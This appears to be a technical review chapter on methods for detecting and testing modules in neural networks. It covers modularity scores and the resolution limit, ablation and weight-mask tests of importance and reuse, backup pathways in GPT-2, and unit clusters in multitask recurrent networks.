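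Even when Q is well above chance, the division that produced it may be one of many that score highly. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, showed that networks typically have exponentially many distinct high-scoring divisions and usually no clear best one. In three metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions could disagree about which nodes belonged to the largest modules and how module sizes were distributed, though they agreed on some other properties. The highest possible Q also depended strongly on the size of the network and the number of modules, so comparing Q between networks of different sizes is risky.

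### The resolution limit

Maximizing Q can also merge groups that are plainly separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy show this with a ring of n cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all linked to one another. Each clique has m nodes, and a single link joins it to the next clique in the ring. A clique has m(m − 1)/2 internal links and two links to neighboring cliques, so its total degree is c = m(m − 1) + 2. The whole ring has L = nc/2 links.

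If each clique is its own group, n links run between groups, which is a share of n/L = 2/c. Each group has a share 1/n of the total degree, so the squared shares add up to n × (1/n)² = 1/n. Merging the cliques into neighbouring pairs halves the number of links between groups but doubles the sum of the squared shares. The two scores are therefore

Q(single cliques) = 1 − 2/c − 1/n

Q(pairs) = 1 − 1/c − 2/n.

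In a ring of n cliques of m nodes each, with one link between neighbouring cliques, merging the cliques in pairs changes modularity Q by 1/c − 1/n, where c = m(m − 1) + 2. Merging therefore raises Q whenever c < n. With 30 cliques of 5 nodes, c is 22, and Q is 0.876 for the true cliques but 0.888 for the pairs. Under the null model, the expected number of links between any two cliques is c/n, or 0.73. Neighbouring cliques have one link, which is more than expected, so it counts as evidence that they belong together. More generally, Fortunato and Barthélemy show that maximizing Q in a network with L links can miss modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, and much larger ones if they have many links to other modules.

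A common remedy multiplies the null-model term by a resolution parameter γ. Merging pairs of cliques in the ring then raises Q only if γ is below n/c, which is 1.36 for the 30 cliques, so a larger γ keeps them apart. But someone has to choose γ without knowing the true clusters. In a ring of 50 cliques of 5 nodes, *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) reports that tuning γ recovered the cliques only when γ was between 5 and 40. Limiting groups to between 2 and 8 nodes recovered them at the default γ of 1, but that requires some idea of their size. When groups differ widely in size, there may be no good value of γ. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) finds that maximizing Q tends both to merge small clusters and to split large ones, and that avoiding both errors at once seems practically impossible.

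Another option is to divide each group again. In a ring of 24 cliques, the hierarchical algorithm in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) merged cliques at its first level and separated them correctly at its second, in all three runs shown. This approach needs a rule for when to stop, because even a random graph can be divided further. Replacing Q with another score can help, but it also needs care, because a method can meet a formal definition of freedom from the resolution limit and still fail to separate the cliques. The Constant Potts Model meets such a definition, but according to *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023), so does a method that returns each connected part of a graph whole. That method would treat the entire ring as one group.

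Researchers can also run a search many times and keep together only the nodes that almost always share a group. This consensus takes more computation, and it helps only when the errors differ between runs. The ring has two equally good ways to pair neighbouring cliques, so the pairings would vary between runs and the consensus could separate the cliques. Fortunato and Barthélemy's other example has two cliques of 20 nodes and two of 5, and the highest Q merges the two small ones. There is only one way to make that mistake, so repeated runs would tend to produce the same merger.

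### The attention heads of GPT-2

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which divided GPT-2's attention heads into five communities with a Q of 0.283, shows why these checks matter. It measures how closely the directions one head writes to match those a later head reads from. Of 28,512 possible channels, it keeps the 1,051 that stand out from others of the same type and layer distance. The main connected part of the graph has 133 heads joined by 717 links, and the communities contain 19 to 38 heads each.

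The paper tests individual links against a null model, but it reports Q without the value that random graphs would reach. Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the highest Q in a random graph with S nodes and link probability p:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/(pS))^(2/3).

For 133 nodes and 717 links, the formula gives a Q of about 0.27. A second formula, for random graphs with a few highly connected hubs, gives about 0.26. GPT-2's score is hardly higher, and one of the ten runs scored only 0.264, so Q provides almost no evidence that the communities are not due to chance.

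These estimates are rough. For the 200-node graph, the formula gives 0.54 instead of 0.49. It also ignores link weights and the fact that heads in the same layer cannot be linked to each other. A proper test would rewire the graph many times, keeping the number of links each head has to earlier and to later layers, then run the same algorithm on every copy. With only 133 heads, this would take little computation.

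The paper does check stability, using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of nodes that two divisions both put together or both keep apart, then adjusts the count so that identical divisions score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. The main division had an average index of 0.84 with those from nine other random seeds, and the lowest value was 0.67. This partly answers the concern about many competing divisions, although ten runs of one algorithm can sample only a few of them. Agreement between runs does not show that the communities are more than chance, because repeated runs on a random graph could also agree. The resolution limit also means that a community could contain smaller groups that the algorithm did not separate. If we ignore link weights, √(L/2) is about 19, while six heads that are all linked to one another share only 15 links.

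The best evidence for one of the five communities comes from freezing the outputs of its 30 heads at their average values. The researcher measured how much better GPT-2 predicted the second copy of a random sequence than the first. Freezing the heads reduced this advantage by 94.7 percent, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the 25 heads that are not induction heads still reduced it by 72.9 percent. But the random sets did not match the community's number of links, so well-connected heads might matter more regardless of which community they belong to. The researcher chose this community because its function was already known, and did not test the other four in this way.

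## Testing clusters by damage and by shared features

A densely connected group of neurons may not have a specific function. Hod and colleagues looked for evidence of function using two proxies, importance and coherence. A group is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to common features of the input. Neither proxy identifies what the function is, so the method can only pick out groups to study more closely.

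### From clusters to comparisons

The procedure starts from a trained image classifier and builds a graph from either the absolute weights or the squared correlations between activations. Hod and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two neurons rank the inputs in the same order by activation and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. They calculate it from activations before the ReLU, because the ReLU would turn all negative values into zero and lose their ranking.

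Spectral clustering then divides either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, so there are four versions of the method. Hod and colleagues split each network-wide cluster into subclusters by layer, because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things. They exclude subclusters that contain only one neuron or fill a whole layer, and compare each of the rest with its 19 matched random groups.

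To measure importance, they set every weight into and out of the subcluster to zero and record the drop in test accuracy. They measure coherence in three ways:

- The class range is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop across classes. A large range suggests that the group serves some classes more than others.
- The visualization score comes from an image that the computer adjusts until it excites the group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features.
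- The output entropy measures how undecided the classifier is about that image. Low entropy suggests that the group's features belong to one class.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Each subcluster gets a rank r from 1 to 20 when compared with its 19 random counterparts, where 1 is the most important or coherent. Its percentile is p = (r − 0.5)/20, which runs from 0.025 to 0.975. For n subclusters, the Fisher statistic is −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ. It averages 0.98 if the ranks are random, and higher values mean that unusually many subclusters rank near the top.

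The effect measure compares the sizes of accuracy drops instead of their ranks. If removing a subcluster lowers accuracy by x points and removing its random counterparts lowers it by μ points on average, the subcluster's effect is 2x/(x + μ). This lies between 0 and 2 and equals 1 when x = μ. The network's score is the average effect over all subclusters.

Suppose a network has four subclusters, and damaging the random groups compared with each one lowers performance by 1 to 2.9 points, with an average of 2. Damaging either of the first two subclusters lowers performance by 3 points, and damaging either of the other two lowers it by 0.5 points. The first two have percentiles of 0.025 and contribute 3.69 each to the Fisher sum, while the others have percentiles of 0.975 and contribute 0.03 each. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 1.86, which is above chance. The individual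 effects are 1.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the effect measure is 0.8. The network has more top-ranking subclusters than chance would produce, yet its average subcluster does less damage than a random group. This can happen because the Fisher statistic uses a logarithm, so a subcluster that ranks first raises it much more than one that ranks last lowers it.

The two numbers can also give conflicting results for a single subcluster. If 18 random groups cause 0.1 points of damage each and one causes 10, their average is 0.62. A subcluster that causes 0.2 points of damage ranks second and contributes 2.59 to the Fisher sum, but its effect is only 0.49. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports such uneven damage in a language model, where a few random sets happened to include neurons the model relied on heavily. When damage is this uneven, 1 is too high a benchmark for chance. In the example,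 another random group drawn from the same distribution would have an expected effect of about 0.36. An effect below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a network's clusters matter less than typical random groups.

### Important clusters and shared visual features

The table shows the results for network-wide clustering, with each Fisher statistic followed by its effect measure in brackets. The figures for the first three networks are averages over five trained copies. A dash means Hod and colleagues did not report the test.

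| Network and data | Accuracy drop, weights | Accuracy drop, activations | Visualization score, weights | Visualization score, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 (1.123) | 1.46 (0.883) | 1.32 (1.003) | 1.34 (1.020) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 (0.837) | 1.73 (1.078) | 1.10 (0.998) | 1.09 (0.933) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 1.40 (0.926) | 1.46 (0.871) | 2.34 (1.327) |
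| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 1.89 (1.129) | 1.72 (1.043) | 1.82 (1.066) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 (1.061) | 1.87 (1.046) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.30 (0.979) | – | – |

Across all four clustering methods, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases, but the effect measure was clearly above 1 in only five, four of them in VGG-16 on ImageNet. The two measures agree in that network, where damaging a subcluster with an effect of 1.205 lowers accuracy about one and a half times as much as damaging the average random group. VGG on CIFAR-10 has unusually many important subclusters, but its effect of 0.682 corresponds to about half the damage of the average random group. Either many of its other subclusters rank low, as in the first example above, or a few very damaging random groups raise the average, as in the second.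 The two summary numbers are not enough to tell which.

Subclusters were often coherent in their visual features but rarely in their effects on classes. The visualization score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases, and four of the five exceptions were in the small convolutional network. Class range passed the same test in only two of 20 cases, and output entropy in four. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for class range was between 0.49 and 0.70, well below chance, which means removing a subcluster damaged the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. The subclusters may detect shapes or textures that many classes share.

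Clusters based on weights scored about as well as those based on activations, so weights alone, without any images, are enough to find groups that pass these tests. For importance, weights gave higher Fisher statistics in the MLP and VGG-16, and activations did in the small convolutional network. The main exception is the visualization score for VGG on CIFAR-10, where activations gave 2.34 and 2.67 and weights only 1.46 and 1.00. Some of this advantage probably arises because correlation clustering groups neurons whose activations vary together, and the visualization score is higher for groups that a single image can excite together.

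Near-copies of the same neuron could also produce these results, since they would cluster together, respond alike and perhaps be important as a set. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG on CIFAR-10 without dropout or L2 regularization, both of which should encourage redundancy. The Fisher statistics for importance fell with weight-based clustering, from 1.50 to 1.27 network-wide and from 1.15 to 0.94 layer by layer, but rose slightly with activation-based clustering. Redundancy therefore doesn't explain all of the results, though it may contribute to the weight-based ones. The check can't be used for coherence, because the paper prints the same unregularized figures for coherence and importance, presumably through a copying error.

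In the "halves" task, MLPs add two digits shown side by side. Hod and colleagues mapped how the neurons in each first-layer cluster correlated with the input pixels and found that almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image. Random groups of neurons showed this preference less strongly. The correlations show where each cluster gets its information, but not what it computes.

### Backup pathways

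Removing a part that does essential work in the intact network can cause little damage, because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in language models recalling facts, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads across the whole range of text used in pretraining, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete.

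Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name to the output. The model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

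In Hod and colleagues' test, a cluster and its backup could both rank as unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if researchers look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They instead remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect of removing them grows. A known backup outranked another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40 percent when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method detects backups for particular heads and not a general response to damage. However, it requires knowing which heads to remove first.

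Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already working against the main part, rather than waiting as dormant backups. If a main neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer and an opposing neuron subtracts 2 in response, removing the main neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 without any backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models judging statements true or false, by gradually moving one or two main neurons from their normal values towards their values for the opposite answer. If a later component is a dormant backup, its contribution E should stay flat until the strength of the main signal, λ, drops below some level. If it constantly opposes the main signal, E should instead follow a straight line, E = a + γλ, with a negative γ.

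The response was close to linear for 68 of 81 components, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. These results favour constant opposition over sudden switching on this task, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve could also fit. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the linear pattern, and all seven were opposing. Under either explanation, the damage from removing a part underestimates its contribution.

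### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation can also overstate importance, because it may put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion removes the information a component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination of signals that no training input produced.

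To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. This constant and zero both remove all the information the output carried about the input, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero and 33.0 percent as much as the component's average output. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component in this test therefore came from spoofing.

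Hod and colleagues' lesions also set the neurons' contributions to zero. Comparing a cluster with random groups of neurons is a fair test only if zero is equally unusual for both. *Calibrated concept profiles* notes that ablation makes neurons with larger activations look more important, so a cluster of unusually active neurons could appear important partly because zero is far from its normal values.

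Replacing activations with values from real inputs does not fully solve the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show why in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using two neurons whose normal joint activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one and the second neuron's value from the other gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any other shape. It is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that are normally inactive. In some constructed examples, such a pathway produced the behaviour that the researcher expected, so the experiment appeared to confirm a wrong explanation.

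### Necessary parts and specialized parts

Even a clean ablation shows only that a part is necessary, not what it does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but some transistors stopped only one game. Those transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The result would probably not carry over to other games.

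Large language models also contain parts that are necessary without being specialized. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that each of 21 models had a very small set of neurons whose removal made the model fail. Removing these neurons from three 70-billion-parameter models destroyed performance on all seven benchmarks tested. Such a set would score very highly for importance, but this result doesn't link it to a particular task.

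Double dissociation is a stronger test of specialization because it requires that removing one group of neurons mainly harms one task and removing another group mainly harms the other. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, 30 percent of neurons appeared specialized for one of two tasks because their activations varied mainly during that task. But removing neurons chosen this way harmed the other task so much that no dissociation appeared. Shared responses, which Hod and colleagues' coherence measures test for, are therefore not enough to establish separate functions.

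Researchers can also test whether a group is sufficient by keeping it and ablating the rest. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* does this for a group of nine neurons across seven layers that is associated with the plural ending "-s". It tests every subset of the nine on 100 prompts where the full group had already proved both necessary and sufficient. It also keeps a set of "always on" neurons active throughout, so the nine are sufficient only together with those neurons.

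## Finding subnetworks with learned weight masks

Most of the tests described so far remove or keep whole neurons. Csordás and colleagues study weights instead, because a neuron may only carry signals for several different computations. Their example is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The current input and the stored state can operate the same gate through separate weights. Saha and colleagues report a related pattern in vision and language models. They found that content and style, or syntax and semantics, use overlapping neurons but can be separated by removing directions in activation space.

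### Learning a mask

Researchers first freeze the weights of a trained network. They then choose a subtask, such as addition in a network that can also multiply, and train a mask on examples of that subtask alone. The mask multiplies each weight by one or zero, never by a fraction, which could rescale the weight and change what the network computes.

Gradient descent cannot adjust zeros and ones directly, so each weight i gets an adjustable number lᵢ. The mask keeps the weight with probability σ(lᵢ), where σ is now the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to an lᵢ of about 2.2. At each training step, the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and calculates

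sᵢ = σ(lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)).

The method keeps the weight if sᵢ is above 0.5. For example, with lᵢ = 2.2 and U₁ = 0.5, it keeps the weight when U₂ is 0.9, which gives sᵢ = 0.58, and removes it when U₂ is 0.95, which gives sᵢ = 0.40. This sampling method is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. Rounding sᵢ to one or zero has no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds when running the network but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

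Csordás and colleagues also add a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, to the loss. The penalty lowers every keep-probability, while the loss on the subtask raises it for weights the subtask needs. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Inverting the mask deletes only these weights, which shows whether other subtasks depend on them.

### Measuring overlap

Two measures compare the masks for two subtasks. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller mask. Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 380, and they have 80 in common. The IoU is 80/400 = 0.2, which suggests little sharing, but the IoMin is 80/100 = 0.8, because most of the smaller subnetwork lies inside the larger one. Even if all 100 weights lay inside the larger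 mask, the IoU would be only 0.26.

### Two operations, then one operation twice

In the first experiment, networks added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which accounts for part of the low IoU.

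The weights showed some specialization, but addition and multiplication also depended on shared weights. In the feedforward network, deleting the addition weights reduced accuracy to 13 percent on addition and 69 percent on multiplication, while deleting the multiplication weights reduced both to 20 percent or less. In the LSTM, either deletion reduced accuracy to 6 percent or less on both operations.

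The double-addition experiment, the earlier example of specialization without reuse, gave a much cleaner separation. The table shows average accuracy after deleting the weights for one of the two sums. Chance accuracy is 1 percent.

| Network | Weights deleted | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both sums together | First sum | 2% | 100% |
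| LSTM, both sums together | Second sum | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | First sum | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | Second sum | 99% | 3% |

The LSTM still computed one sum with 100 percent accuracy after the weights for the other were deleted. This is the evidence that it had learned addition twice, since deleting a shared adder would have destroyed both sums. The other sum's 2 percent accuracy would be weak evidence alone, because each sum has its own input and output neurons, and deleting the connections to those neurons is enough to destroy the sum.

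Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect a shared adder. They copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers of a feedforward network received no information about which sum they were computing. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. This also shows that one adder is enough for the task.

Deleting the weights for one sum from the hidden layers only, with the input and output layers unmasked, still left accuracy at about 90 percent on both sums. The network seems to contain several subnetworks that can each add. A mask therefore identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a subtask, and other sets may exist.

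### Digits, commands, equations and photographs

Csordás and colleagues next made weight sharing more useful by training a network on 11 versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. A new first layer can undo the scrambling, so the later layers could be the same for every version. The researchers reset the first layer each time, trained weights and masks together, and froze the weights that each mask kept. While the network had free weights left, new versions shared less than 20 percent of their weights with earlier ones, although full sharing was possible. Sharing rose only when capacity ran out, first in the small output layer, or, in the later layers, when the masks started with a keep-probability of 0.88 for old weights and 0.27 for new ones.

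Two experiments on symbolic tasks tested whether networks apply general rules. One used SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. With these masks applied, accuracy on combinations such as "jump twice" fell sharply, and the LSTM's mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. They conclude that the networks use separate weights for particular combinations, even where one rule covers them all.

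They found the same pattern in the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They trained transformers separately on five kinds of problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. Masks learned on easy problems consistently lowered accuracy on hard ones.

These two results are weaker evidence against reuse than the double-addition result. The penalty favors keeping as few weights as possible to handle the examples used to train the mask. A shortcut may be enough to handle "jump" on its own, so the mask could remove a general rule that the full network uses. Hard mathematics problems might also need extra weights for legitimate reasons, such as handling longer numbers.

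For image classifiers, the researchers trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes left out. In a small convolutional network with dropout, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without dropout the fall was roughly a third smaller, and in ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it was close to 100 percent. With the mask trained without airplanes, the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

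Csordás and colleagues interpret these falls as evidence that the network relies on weights that serve a single class. But a large fall does not imply a large separate module, because mask training can lower the loss by disabling the class left out of the training images. If those images include no airplanes, any probability the network assigns to "airplane" raises the loss, and training may disable the class by cutting a few critical connections.

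### Why training copies instead of sharing

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network learns a second copy of a part more easily than it learns to route data to a shared one. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to deliver either pair of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, then send the answer to the right outputs. An ordinary network can route data only through its weights, which also transform it. Routing data unchanged requires weights with a special structure, and the experiments suggest that training rarely finds it. In the two arithmetic experiments, the amount of sharing depended more on whether tasks had common inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation.

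A transformer's attention heads help only partly with reusing weights. A transformer can apply one multiplier at several positions in the same layer, so it could use the same multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has different weights.

### Working subnetworks in random networks

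Choosing which weights to delete can be a form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks on networks whose random weights stayed fixed. The masked networks reached 95.3 percent accuracy on MNIST and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 percent. When the researchers replaced each weight with a constant of the same sign and rescaled the weights the mask kept, accuracy on MNIST reached 98.0 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for ordinary training.

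Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended this to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They kept 30 percent of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3 percent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with slightly more weights. They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of working well, the probability that none of S subnetworks does is about (1 − q)^S. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so S becomes enormous as the network grows and this probability approaches zero.

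Finding a mask that solves a subtask therefore doesn't show that the original network solves it the same way. The random-network results show that learned masks can have a large capacity to learn a task themselves, although *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) defends their use on the ground that this capacity is small.

Csordás and colleagues reply that their masks select from trained weights and are trained on examples the network can already solve, so the easiest solution to find should be the one the network already uses. They tested this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except a large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked. A smaller version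 of that network behaved like the rest. The masks were also repeatable, with an average IoU of 93 percent between two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

The amount of sharing measured still depends on the researcher's settings. If the penalty is too weak, masks keep unnecessary weights and exaggerate the overlap, and if it is too strong, they lose essential ones. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, raise the penalty strength α until accuracy starts to fall, then reduce it slightly. They report that the exact value matters little. However, the share of common weights also changes with network size, and networks too small for their task share more, so they rely mainly on how deleting weights affects accuracy rather than on overlap.

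### Subnetworks for parts of a rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for subnetworks that compute parts of a single task. Their networks received four pictures and had to pick the odd one out. In one version, three of the pictures showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. A network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn the combination as one template.

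Lepori and colleagues trained a weight mask for the "inside" condition and tested it on two sets of examples, one where the odd picture broke only the "inside" condition and one where it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network computes the conditions separately, the weights the mask keeps should do better on the first set, and the network without those weights should do better on the second. They tested two convolutional networks on three visual rules and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammatical agreement.

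The masked networks favoured the right condition in all 16 combinations of network, task and condition, but the difference after deletion was statistically significant in only eight. In one task, for example, ResNet-50 appeared to handle contact in a small separate subnetwork but to spread shape counting more widely.

Lepori and colleagues also ran the same procedure on random networks. In ResNet-50, the subnetworks found with masks were about as selective in random networks as in trained ones, with no significant difference in any of six comparisons. Deletion was more informative, distinguishing trained from random networks in seven of ten comparisons, including all four in BERT-Small. However, the researchers tried 24 mask settings for each condition and chose the one that gave the strongest modular pattern after deletion. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of searching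 again, so the comparison favours the trained networks.

Overlap between masks was less informative. In one ResNet-50, masks for "inside" and for the number of shapes had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers. The "inside" masks kept about 27 percent of the weights and the number masks about 15 percent, so random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.1. The low overlap therefore does not show that training separated the two conditions.

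Lepori and colleagues point out that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a subnetwork that performs a general operation within SCAN, such as "repeat". Lepori and colleagues' own results are more favourable to compositional solutions, but they concern specialization rather than reuse, since no task requires the same condition in two places. The grammatical tasks come closest to requiring this, because the network must determine whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is. Finding separate subnetworks for the two is good evidence of specialization, but it could also be another case of a network doing similar work twice. Pretraining on general text made the separation in BERT-Small more consistent, while pretraining on images had no clear effect on ResNet-50.

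### Reuse in language models

Language models provide the main evidence that training can produce reusable parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium performs the name task described earlier and a task in which it must give the colour of one object in a list. About 78 percent of the attention heads that mattered were common to both tasks, and experiments that changed these heads' activations indicated that they had largely the same function in each.

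*Circuit Compositions* (2024) used learned masks to study text-editing operations in a transformer. The subnetwork for copying lay largely inside the others, and similar operations shared more components. The unmodified subnetwork for repeating text could copy with 90 percent accuracy. Combining subnetworks was less reliable. The one for reversing text scored 96 percent on reversal, but only 45 percent after the researchers merged it with the one for swapping.

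The same objection applies to these studies because they count shared heads or other components, and two tasks could use different weights within the same head. A head in GPT-2 Medium contains about 260,000 weights. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) later reports that similar tasks also share more neurons in six large models. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) combines weight masks for several rules in a small network under sparse training, and the network keeps the individual abilities. But *CircuitTree* (2026) notes that earlier attempts combined only a handful of subnetworks.

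*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests reuse more directly. It selects attention heads on a task written in symbols, then intervenes on the same heads when the task is written in ordinary language. The heads still affect the answers, which supports partial reuse. But both versions require a yes or no, so the heads might be reused only for the final step of producing the answer, not for the reasoning before it.

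## Unit clusters in networks trained on many tasks

Language models learn many tasks because their training text happens to contain them. To study how learning many tasks shapes a network, researchers can instead choose the tasks and train a small network on all of them. Neuroscientists have done this with recurrent networks of a few hundred units. At that size, they can remove each group of units in turn and retest the network on every task.

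### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, most adapted from experiments on animals. The network receives one or two stimuli, each a direction on a circle, and outputs a direction. Stimuli arrive through two sets of inputs, or modalities, which could represent motion and colour. Another input signals when to wait, and 20 rule inputs, one per task, indicate which task to perform.

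The tasks share many operations. In the simplest ones, the network responds towards the stimulus, and in the "anti" versions it responds in the opposite direction. In decision tasks, it compares two stimuli and chooses the stronger, sometimes while ignoring one modality. Several tasks add a delay, so the network must hold the stimulus in memory. In matching tasks, it responds only if two successive stimuli match, or only if they differ. Training mixed all 20 tasks at random and adjusted every weight. The loss did not reward dividing the network into parts.

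### Task variance

Yang and colleagues measure a unit's involvement in a task by its task variance, which is how much its activity varies between stimuli within that task. For unit i and task A,

TVᵢ(A) = ⟨(rᵢ(j, t) − r̄ᵢ(t))²⟩,

where rᵢ(j, t) is the unit's activity on trial j at time t, r̄ᵢ(t) is its average over all trials at that time, and the angle brackets denote an average over trials and times. The calculation leaves out the units' internal noise and the waiting period before the stimulus.

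Suppose a unit's activity for four stimuli is 1, 3, 1 and 3 in one task and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in another. Its task variance is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, even though its average activity is the same in both. Task variance therefore misses signals that are constant across stimuli. A unit that only indicates which task is under way has zero task variance, so the analysis excludes it.

Yang and colleagues divide each remaining unit's 20 task variances by the largest of the 20, then use k-means to group units with similar profiles. They try every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and keep the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when units lie close to the rest of their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. This gave about 15 clusters in their main example network.

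These clusters are purely functional, since the method does not use the weights to find them. Units in the same cluster can have quite different weights because they respond most strongly to different stimulus directions. The method also requires at least two clusters, so it cannot show that a network has none.

### What happens when a cluster is removed

Yang and colleagues then lesioned each cluster by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialized for the anti tasks, one for decisions based on the first modality, and one for decisions based on the second. Another was used for both immediate decisions and decisions that required memory. Clusters like this last one are evidence of reuse as well as specialization, because they correspond to an operation that several tasks require.

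The clearest test used two tasks with the same stimuli. In one, the network had to base its decision on the first modality and ignore the second, and in the other it had to do the reverse. Most units fell into three groups, active mainly in the first task, mainly in the second, or equally in both. Removing the first group destroyed performance on the first task and left the other tasks intact, while removing the second group made the network fail the second task. Removing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The two specialized groups appear to select the relevant modality and pass it to the shared group, which makes the decision.

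The wiring fits this account. Among units with similar preferred directions, each specialized group excited itself, strongly inhibited the other and excited the shared group. Clustering a graph built from absolute weights, as Filan and colleagues do, might put the two specialized groups in the same cluster, because the strong inhibition between them would count as a strong link.

The researchers also found reuse when they combined rule inputs. They switched on the inputs for "anti" and "delayed response" and set the input for "immediate response" to −1. The network then performed the delayed anti task well, although that task's own rule input was off. Combining inputs in this way failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between tasks in a form that let rule inputs be added and subtracted.

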